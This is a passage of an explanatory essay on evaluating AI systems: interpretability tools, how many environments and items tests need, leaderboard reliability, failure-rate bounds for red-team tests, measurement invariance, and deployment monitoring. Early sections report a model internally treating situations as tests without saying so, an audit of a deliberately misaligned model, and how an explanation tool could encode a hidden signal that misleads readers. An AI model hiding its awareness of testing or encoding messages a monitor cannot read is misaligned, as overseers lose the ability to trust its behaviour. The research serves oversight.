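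In Llama 3 8B, the activations for a word such as "France" resembled those for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four datasets, between 86% and 98% of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) matched class words better with descriptions of the same class than with other descriptions. In another experiment, a small transformer with a nonlinear output layer was trained on modular division. It got about 95% of answers right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right, which suggests that a linear output encourages linear structure.

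However, the theorem applies only if a single linear readout works in all contexts, including those in Q, and that is most of what a user of probes would want to know. Only experiments can show whether truth or deception meets this condition, and the truth probes that failed on counting tasks give a reason to doubt it.

Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while its components changed. A claim about the algorithm could therefore hold under more conditions than a claim about particular attention heads.

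Individual neurons may also be more interpretable than researchers thought. In an October 2026 post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neurons are part of the model, so retraining an SAE with a new seed can't change them, but the names people give them still depend on the examples those people read.

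### Is usefulness enough?

Another response is to stop looking for the true mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the move by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recommends testable proxy tasks on today's models and cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. A feature that reliably detects a problem on held-out tasks is useful even if no one can say exactly what it represents.

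This avoids many disputes about identifiability, but the conclusions then depend heavily on which held-out tasks are chosen. In the answerability study, for example, results varied greatly with the dataset the new questions came from. Joshi and colleagues see their causal approach as complementary, because it can help explain when success on a proxy task should carry over.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Lindsey reports that tools for turning activations into text are proving practical and already support monitors in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a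 main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the model under study, one that learns to describe an activation in words and another that learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

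The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the first copy could write "harbour" whenever the model represents its input as a probable test, and the second could learn to decode it, which would give excellent reconstruction but mislead a human reader. However, the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models in the study.

The closest thing to a test under unfamiliar conditions is an auditing benchmark in which AI agents had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This shows that the descriptions can help an investigator who then looks for other evidence. But a monitor that acts on them automatically needs error rates for each new kind of input. Researchers could measure these by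 placing known facts in unfamiliar languages, file formats or tool outputs, checking that the model uses them, and counting how often the descriptions report them correctly.

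## How many conditions must be tested to claim a range?

A claim about a range of conditions needs a sample of conditions as well as a sample of items. Suppose researchers test such a monitor on 1,000 documents in each of five unfamiliar file formats. They then have 5,000 documents but only five examples of a change in format. If users start sending a sixth format, testing more documents in the first five would have done little to help predict the monitor's error rate on the new one. The same is true of an agent tested at five companies or a probe tested on five datasets.

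### Items and environments

Let an environment be any set of conditions that many items share, such as a company's software, a dataset or a file format. Evaluators draw $k$ environments at random and test $m$ items in each. If the true score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$ between environments, and single items have one of $\sigma_I$ within an environment, the variance of the average score is

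$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{km}$$

More items per environment shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent succeeds about 80% of the time, so that pass-or-fail items vary by about 40 points within an environment, and its true score varies by 6 points between environments:

| Environments | Items in each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 800 | 2.76 |
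| 5 | Unlimited | 2.68 |
| 10 | 400 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 67 | 2.00 |

Doubling the number of items barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of environments cuts it by almost a third. If setting up an environment costs as much as running 100 items, the first and last designs cost the same. Treating the first design's 2,000 items as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is too low because they provide only about as much information as 200 independent items.

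Even 2.83 understates the uncertainty, because evaluators have to estimate the 6-point spread from the same five environments. Allowing for that, the 95% interval for the average is about plus or minus 8 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the interval for the score in one more environment is plus or minus 19 points.

Researchers in meta-learning, who train models to learn new tasks quickly, divide error in a similar way. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) splits it into a part due to too few examples per task, a part due to too few tasks, and a part that depends on how closely the tasks are related.

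Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, extends the calculation to several kinds of condition at once. Each kind contributes its own variance, which shrinks only as the test includes more conditions of that kind. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this to benchmarks graded by language models. If some of these judges favour particular systems, only adding judges, not items, can reduce the resulting error.

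Differences between items are sometimes the main source of error. In an analysis of MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to them. Adding items was therefore the right first step, but once the researchers had used all the available items, they could reduce the error further only by also varying the prompts.

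### What an agent leaderboard can rank

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied generalizability theory to the Princeton-based Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs from 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, ranging from customer service to competitive programming. They modelled the log-odds of success in each run as a sum of random effects for the benchmark, task, model, scaffold and their combinations.

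Differences between tasks accounted for about 33% of the variance, differences between benchmarks for 26%, and unexplained variation for 24%. Lasting differences between models accounted for only 3%. This matters greatly for absolute scores but less for rankings, since a hard task lowers every model's log-odds equally and cancels out when all the models attempt it. Rankings change when particular models do unusually well on particular benchmarks or with particular scaffolds. For $b$ benchmarks, $c$ scaffolds and $n$ tasks in total, the reliability of a ranking of models is

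$$\frac{V}{V+\dfrac{V_1}{b}+\dfrac{V_2}{c}+\dfrac{V_3}{bc}+\dfrac{T}{n}}$$

$V$ is the variance between models that persists across benchmarks and scaffolds. $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ are the variances of advantages specific to a benchmark, a scaffold and a benchmark-scaffold pair, and $T$ is all the variance from task to task. Reliability is the squared correlation between the measured differences between models and the lasting ones, so a value of 1 means a perfect correlation.

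Hardy and colleagues' central estimates imply values of about 0.61, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.30 for $V$, $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.47. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks raises it to 0.76, and adding a second scaffold would raise it to nearly 0.85. Hardy and colleagues projected a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.75, for a fixed number of tasks.

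Analysing each benchmark separately gave model reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited tasks would raise these by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. However, rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold from the same data had a reliability of at least 0.935. A company choosing between finished agents can therefore rely on the rankings far more than one choosing a model for its own scaffold, at least for tasks like those in the benchmark.

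Spreading tasks more widely can also save money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, with a projected reliability of 0.71.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of the models' lasting abilities against four other agent benchmarks. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores. However, each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences in correlation was clearly distinguishable from zero. Agreement with other benchmarks also does not show whether the estimates predict performance on real work.

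The scaffolds are a weak sample too. Each benchmark has only two or three, developers often built them alongside the benchmark, and 11 of the 13 appear on only one benchmark each. But the formula treats them as random draws from a wider population. Hardy and colleagues say that pooling the data doesn't correct for selective evaluation or reporting.

### How many datasets make a ranking stable?

*STRABLE* (2026) asks this about machine learning on tables that contain text as well as numbers. It compares 445 pipelines, most of which combine a way of encoding text with a learning algorithm, on 108 tables. Here each whole table is one draw from a population. If two pipelines differ by $\Delta$ on average, and their difference has a standard deviation of $\nu$ from table to table, a benchmark of $N$ tables puts them in the right order with probability

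$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt N}{\nu}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With a gap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 8, 108 tables give the right order 90% of the time. Reaching 97.5% would take about 250.

The researchers repeatedly drew two separate sets of 54 tables and compared the rankings. About 7% of pairs of pipelines were in a different order. Since both sets contain sampling error, each should be closer to the ranking over the whole population than to the other. They used this to estimate how a single benchmark would compare with the population ranking:

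| Tables | Rank correlation with the population | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.86 | 7% |
| 54 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 108 | 0.93 | 3.5% |

Using four times as many tables halves the share of wrong pairs. The last row is partly extrapolated, and the correlation could plausibly be between 0.90 and 0.95.

"The population" here means tables like these, which the researchers selected by hand from 33 sources. Some kinds of table gave very different rankings. The ranking on the six food tables had a correlation of only 0.27 with the full ranking, lower than chance would explain for six tables. The correlation between the rankings on the third of tables with the shortest text entries and the third with the longest was 0.09, so about 45% of pairs swapped places. Someone working with long text would learn little from the overall ranking, even though 108 tables are enough to estimate it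 well.

### Testing fewer items on new models

Since extra items within an environment add so little, evaluators could run fewer items in each environment and test more environments. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined how well a small part of a benchmark predicts the full score. With a random tenth of the items, the average error was 3.2 points across 44 text benchmarks and 5.5 points across 10 agent benchmarks, which often have far fewer items.

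Occasionally the error is much larger, because a random subset happens to be easy or hard for every model. If one model's score has a standard error of $e$, and the models' results on single items have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average error across $M$ models has a standard deviation of

$$e\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

With $e=4.3$ points and $\rho=0.3$, this is 2.6 points for ten models and still 2.4 for a thousand, because testing more models on the same items can't remove an error they share. Error that comes from having few environments similarly remains when more items are tested.

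Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and runs five helper models on a larger pool of items. It keeps the subset on which the helpers' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. To test this under shift, the researchers built subsets with one group of models and used them to score another. These are the average errors in points:

| Method | From weak models to strong ones | To new model families | From older models to newer ones |
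|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Random subset | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| ZipBench | 2.43 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 5.63 | 7.26 | 8.23 |

The last three methods, which choose items using patterns in earlier models' results, did worse than random selection under every shift. BestRand beats random selection by only about 0.3 points on average, though it also makes large errors less common. In all these tests the models changed but the items came from the same benchmarks, so the results don't show how well a subset would predict scores in a new environment.

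### When no failures appear

For rare failures, evaluators often have no failures to average. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests. If a model passes all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

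The limit applies to P. If no kind of input is more than $B$ times as common in use as in the test, the reweighting formula gives

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]\le B\,R_P(f)$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in use rises from 0.1% to 5% if some inputs may be 50 times as common in use as in the test, because all the failures could be among those inputs. If some inputs in use never appear in the test, $B$, the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the test, is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

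Prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. To account for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.19%. This formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. If an expert makes a hundred attempts to break a model and adapts each one to the result of the previous attempt, they count as only one independent trial.

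The rule of three also assumes that evaluators fix the number of trials in advance, but they may check the results as they go and stop when the limit looks low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that stays valid however often evaluators check.

The method works like a series of bets against a supposed failure rate $u$. A gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each trial by $1+\lambda(u-X)$, where $X$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is at least $u$, the expected amount never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, the evaluators can reject $u$. With $\lambda=1$ and no failures in $n$ trials, this happens when $(1+u)^n=20$, which again gives $u\approx3/n$.

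A single failure would multiply that gambler's money by $u$, wiping out nearly all of it, so Li and colleagues spread the money over bets of many sizes and starting times. If they know the weights for a shift and none exceeds $B$, they can also correct for the shift by weighting each failure and keeping the bet size $\lambda$ at or below $1/B$. With $B=50$, the largest allowed bet is $\lambda=1/50$, and 3,000 trials without a failure again give a limit of 5%.

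One approach is to put an upper limit on the probability that the next run contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, since developers can fix or plan for the known kinds. In simulations based on real coding sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring that limit below 10%.

### Ten environments without a failure

Evaluators can treat each environment as one trial. Suppose an agent passes in an environment if it scores at least 70% there, and it passes in all ten environments that evaluators drew at random. If $p$ is the share of all environments in which it would fail, solving $(1-p)^{10}=0.05$ gives a 95% upper bound of about 26%, so the agent could still fail in about a quarter of all environments. Testing more items in each environment would make the ten results more certain but wouldn't lower that bound.

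| To show that the agent fails in at most | Environments needed if all pass | If one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of environments | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Few interpretability studies test close to this many conditions. The earlier study of answerability features tested them on four new datasets. Even if a feature had worked on all four, and the four had been chosen at random, it could still fail on up to 53% of datasets.

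These calculations depend on random draws from a defined population. Suppose an agent will work at 100 client companies and fails at the 26 that use an old database system. If evaluators draw ten companies at random, they will miss all 26 only about 4% of the time. An engineer who picks the ten with the best documentation might miss them every time, because companies with old systems often have poor documentation. The 5% in the calculation would then not be the engineer's chance of missing the failures.

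Hand-picked environments are still useful for finding failures, and choosing difficult ones can work better than choosing at random. But the share of them that pass doesn't estimate the share that would pass in the whole population.

Sometimes there is no fixed population of conditions to sample from. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumption that environments are drawn independently a strong limitation, since new environments often depend on earlier ones. Its example is an agent whose actions help determine which situations it meets next. A random sample of this year's clients is not a random sample of next year's clients, especially if the agent's success attracts a new kind of client.

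### The average and the worst environment

An average can be precise even when some of the results in it are very poor. If the scores of the agent that averages 80% follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 6 points between environments, its lowest score will typically be about 73% across five environments and about 65% across 100. Testing more environments makes the average more precise but doesn't improve the agent's performance in the worst of them.

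The worst score can be much lower if scores don't follow a bell curve. If the agent scored zero in one environment in 50, its average would fall by only 1.6 points. A random sample of ten environments would include none of these failures 82% of the time, and a sample of 59 would include none 30% of the time. The earlier bounds for worst-case subpopulations don't solve this, because they can only reweight environments already in the sample.

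### Choosing after looking at the results

Suppose 20 models are equally good, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, because the top-scoring model is usually one whose score was raised by chance. Retesting that model in fresh environments removes this bias, but testing it on more items in the same environments removes only the part due to the choice of items.

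Clean safety tests have the same problem. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, on 3,000 trials each, every version has a 5% chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one version shows no failures is 64%. To keep 95% confidence across all 20, the developer can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the upper limit on each clean version's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The increase is modest, but the developer has to count every version tested, including the ones that failed.

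Picking the best of many candidates also takes more environments. *STRABLE* bounds the chance that the wrong one of $K$ pipelines comes first by adding up each rival's chance of beating the best, which gives at most

$$(K-1)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt N}{\nu}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ and $\nu$ belong to the rival that is hardest to tell from the best. For a 5% limit, 445 pipelines need about five times as many tables as two would. The true requirement is probably lower, because most of the 444 rivals are far behind and have almost no chance of winning.

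## How should a claim about a range of conditions be stated and checked?

An average over many environments is hard to interpret if the same score means different things in different environments. Suppose a model scores 73% on an arithmetic test in English and 62% on the same test translated into Swahili. The model may be worse at arithmetic in Swahili, or the translation may contain badly worded questions.

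### Does a score mean the same thing in every condition?

Comparing the two scores requires what psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, calls measurement invariance. A test has this property if test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in every group or condition. With $\theta$ for ability and $g$ for the condition,

$$p(\text{score}\mid\theta,g)=p(\text{score}\mid\theta)$$

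A single question that violates this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF).

The Rasch model, the simplest model of test scores, gives the chance of a right answer as $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. A language model with an arithmetic ability of 1 gets arithmetic questions of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time. Suppose its arithmetic is equally good in Swahili, but unclear wording in the Swahili version raises the difficulty of four questions in ten by 1.14. It gets those four right only 47% of the time, and its overall score drops to 62%.

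Researchers can't always detect such a problem from scores alone. Scores depend only on the difference $\theta-b$, so a translation that made every question harder by the same amount would produce the same scores as an equal fall in ability. To look for DIF, researchers therefore need anchors, which are questions they assume to be equally hard in both languages.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models on each of two translated benchmarks: MGSM, which has mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, which has exam questions in seven. They used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. On average across languages, 48% of the other MGSM questions and 32% of the other Global MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English version.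 The figures for Swahili were 63% and 69%. If a model had a 50% chance of answering such a question correctly in English, translation typically changed that chance by about 38 percentage points.

Shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel in an overall score. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so stronger models may handle awkward translations better. Rankings were also less affected than individual questions. Half-sized tests built from one language's difficulty estimates ranked models in much the same order as the full test in another language, with median correlations of 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU.

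Differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of models can change how the models rank. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes a check for DIF in HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Closed models passed 78% of the items on average and open-weight models passed 51%. That gap alone doesn't show DIF, because the closed models may be better at refusing. The check compares models from the two groups that have the same estimated ability, and an item shows DIF if one group still passes it more often.

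*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody can claim invariance for MMLU when developers have fine-tuned the models on different data. A model that is better at law can get a higher average even if it is much worse at chemistry. The leaderboard still ranks models on that dataset, but the average doesn't measure the same ability in each model. Estimates of difficulty also depend on which models are sampled, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that it is far from clear what population of language models a sample should represent.

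Scoring can break invariance even if the questions are equally hard. Some bias tests use the probability a model assigns to a text, but *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that the same content can take very different numbers of tokens in different languages, so these scores are not in the same units. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), every AI evaluator tested gave average scores that differed significantly between languages.

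### From a score to a supported claim

Measurement invariance is one of several assumptions that connect a score to a claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this inference as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurements $M$ and the assumptions $A$ together imply the claim $I$. They adapt a four-step procedure from educational testing. The steps are to define the intended inference, state the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

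They apply it to the claim that error rates on ImageNet reflect error rates on image classification in general. This takes three inferences, each with its own evidence:

| Inference | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| From the test images to others like them | The test set is large enough for precise estimates | Researchers reused the same images for years |
| From ImageNet to other image benchmarks | 16 models kept nearly the same order on other image tasks | Scores fall sharply, even after small changes to the data |
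| From benchmarks to image classification | The 1,000 classes cover a wide range of objects | About 20% of the images have several plausible labels |

ImageNet's "top-5" rule counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses, even if the other four are unrelated to the picture. If a picture shows a miniature schnauzer in a street, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" pass, while the more plausible guesses of two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fail.

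Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the claim from scores to rankings, which they consider enough for tracking progress in the field.

Claims based on low scores should also specify the conditions they cover. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. This result supports the claim that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. It doesn't establish that such outcomes are unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families and interviews later revealed important influences that the survey had missed.

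Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also start from the claim, but ask whether it is about a criterion or a construct. Evaluators can measure a criterion directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, but can measure a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, only indirectly. High scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems are reasonable evidence that a model can answer the textbook questions accurately. A claim of expert-level reasoning needs much more, including evidence that the problems cover all the parts of reasoning and that scores agree with other measures of it. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a benchmark may support the narrow claim even if it doesn't support the broad one.

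Neither framework specifies the exact number to estimate. For that, Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow the estimand from international guidelines for clinical trials. An estimand is the precise quantity a study aims to estimate, and they define it by four components:

- the population or scope of use
- how evaluators obtain the data and handle problems such as missing labels
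- the metric for each item
- how the results combine into one figure

On a benchmark for following formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B got 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones right, while Mistral 7B got 80% and 45%. If the test contains only these two kinds of question, Llama leads as long as hard questions make up less than 47% of it. A claim that one model follows formats better therefore has to specify the mix of easy and hard questions.

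Testing on a random sample can also rank methods in the wrong order. Binette and Reiter compared two methods of predicting house prices in California, a linear model with a typical error of about $200,000 and a decision tree with a typical error of $74,000. In 75% of random samples of 2,000 districts, the linear model had the lower error in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a sample and tests on the rest. Most samples missed a few unusual districts where the linear model predicted prices of minus several million dollars.

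The definition should include how the data were handled, because that changes what the result means. When Binette and others evaluated a system that groups patents by inventor, annotators started from the system's groups and corrected the obvious errors. The score therefore measured agreement with a corrected version of the system's output, which may still have contained some of the system's mistakes.

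Published benchmarks often lack basic statistical tests, definitions and justification. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. About half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition, and only half justified their claim to measure what they were supposed to. Statistical tests deal only with sampling error, so even the 16% that used them may not have considered changes in conditions.

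### A model claim for A and B

An estimand normally describes one target population. A claim about a range must also state which shifts it covers and how much the result may change. Suppose the company whose users' questions were 45% to 70% coding, with the rest about law, wants to replace B with A because A is cheaper. A leads at every mix in that range, but its 1.75-point lead at 45% coding has a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6, so the data don't establish that A beats B throughout the range.

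The company can narrow the range to mixes with at least 52% coding, where the interval stays above zero. Or it can keep the range and make a weaker claim:

| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | Single questions in English about coding or law from the company's current customers |
| Conclusion and tolerance | A's accuracy is no more than 3 points below B's |
| Allowed shifts | Coding makes up 45% to 70% of the questions, and A's lead within each subject is at most 1.5 points lower than on the benchmark |
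| Evidence | 1,000 items, which put the lower 95% limit on A's lead at −1.1 points for 45% coding, or −2.6 after subtracting 1.5 |
| Events that void the claim | A new version of either model; a new language, subject or tool; a month with a coding share outside the range; or a check on real questions that puts A more than 3 points behind |

The s-value of 0.87 for A's lead can't replace these entries, because it covers changes in the subject mix but not sampling error or changes within a subject. The 1.5 points are an assumption that the benchmark can't test, since its items come from only one environment.

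"The company should use A" is a further claim. For a decision, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the rule reflect the costs and benefits, be fair to different groups and have no harmful wider effects. A is 5 points worse than B on law, so customers who ask only about law would get worse answers even if the average stays within the tolerance.

### Checking the claim in use

The company can monitor its users' questions with a two-sample test, which gives a p-value: how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as the old and new data do. With enough data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. If coding fell from 60% to 59% of questions between two months with 100,000 questions each, the p-value would be below 0.00001, but A's lead would shrink by only 0.15 points. If a new law changed the right answers to old questions, a test on the questions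 alone would not detect the change.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give examples of both problems. Their model predicts which users of a music streaming service will fail to renew their subscriptions, and the true outcomes arrive 37 days later. They followed it for 12 weeks and added five data faults. In week 6, user profiles were missing for a large share of the records, but repairing this would hardly have improved the predictions. In week 8, performance fell sharply and the share of users who left nearly doubled. The decline in performance also occurred without the added faults, and their method failed to predict it.

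Repeated checks can also produce false alarms. The researchers tested for each fault at a significance level of 0.1. Checking for five faults every week for 12 weeks takes 60 tests, so up to six false alarms would be expected even if nothing had changed.

A detected shift can also have different causes. If recorded listening falls, users may have lost interest, or a fault in the data pipeline may have replaced some of their activity with zeros. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. Reweighting assumes that the users changed. Optimal transport, which pairs new records with similar old ones and copies their outcomes, assumes that only the recording changed. These are the average errors in the estimates:

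| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity of half the users recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had changed, each correction was worse than none. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the data fault on old records with known outcomes, then reweight those records using only variables that the fault didn't affect. In a larger test on 12 datasets with missing data, this reduced the average error in the F1 estimate from 0.048 with no correction to 0.026. For predicting loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified the fault, and errors increased as more faults went unidentified.

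The distinction matters because a change in users may call for retraining the model, while a broken pipeline needs repair. Similarly, a faulty search could lower the accuracy of a chatbot that searches a company's documents, even if what users ask hasn't changed.

With labelled spot checks, the company does not need to find the cause first. Checking the assumption about A's lead within each subject would take many labelled questions, about 3,200 to estimate the lead on coding alone to within 1.5 points. Checking the conclusion itself takes fewer. If A's true lead is 1.75 points, running both models on about 700 randomly chosen user questions gives an 80% chance of confirming that A is no more than 3 points behind. The company has to repeat this check because the questions must come from the period in which it relies on the claim.

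### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act already connects evaluation with the conditions of use. Mukundan and colleagues explain that its requirements for high-risk systems cover testing and whether the data suit the context. Article 10(2)(d) addresses assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and Articles 13 to 15 cover information for the organisations that deploy a system, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A benchmark that measured something other than risk could therefore place a model in the wrong category.

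The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk management framework. According to Mukundan and colleagues, it calls for developers to show that a system is valid and reliable before it is deployed. The accompanying Playbook recommends documenting assumptions, consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions for which it was validated.

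Mukundan and colleagues propose organising such requirements around a "Validity Case" for each claim that affects people's rights or opportunities. The institution would state the intended population, setting and period, and list the changes that require a new evaluation, such as a new model, patient group or workflow. It would also name someone with the authority to suspend the system. If the evidence supported only a limited use, only that use would be allowed. If an important assumption failed, the institution would have to suspend the affected uses and reconsider past decisions. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this would work in practice.

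The conditions of use include the people who use the system. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but participants using them identified relevant medical conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources. Some participants gave the models incomplete information, and some didn't follow good advice.

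### Can an open-ended system have a target population?

All these methods require someone to describe the intended use, which may be impossible for a general chatbot. Mukundan and colleagues point out that anyone can write down a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but this doesn't show that future users' inputs will follow it. Past conversations can't show this either, because what people type next depends partly on the model's replies. If one model asks clarifying questions and another answers at once, the same users will send them different messages, and replaying old conversations leaves out that difference.

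They reply that narrower claims remain possible. A restricted workflow may have a predictable mix of inputs. In other settings, tests on plausible scenarios can support claims with explicit limits on tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. The claim about A and B is limited in this way to coding shares from 45% to 70%, and it must hold for every share in that range, so nobody needs to predict which one will occur.

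The reply is convincing for claims whose limits the company can enforce, for example by accepting only certain file types. It is less convincing for public safety claims. A developer may show that a chatbot rarely helps with cyberattacks in the ten languages it was tested in, but users can write in other languages. Many narrow claims together also don't show that A is better than B in general.

In a randomised trial, nobody has to specify the distribution of questions in advance. The company assigns users to A or B at random, and they ask whatever questions come up, including any that depend on earlier replies. The result applies to the combination of model, users and workflow in the trial. Applying it to another group, such as doctors who join next year, again requires assumptions about what stays the same.
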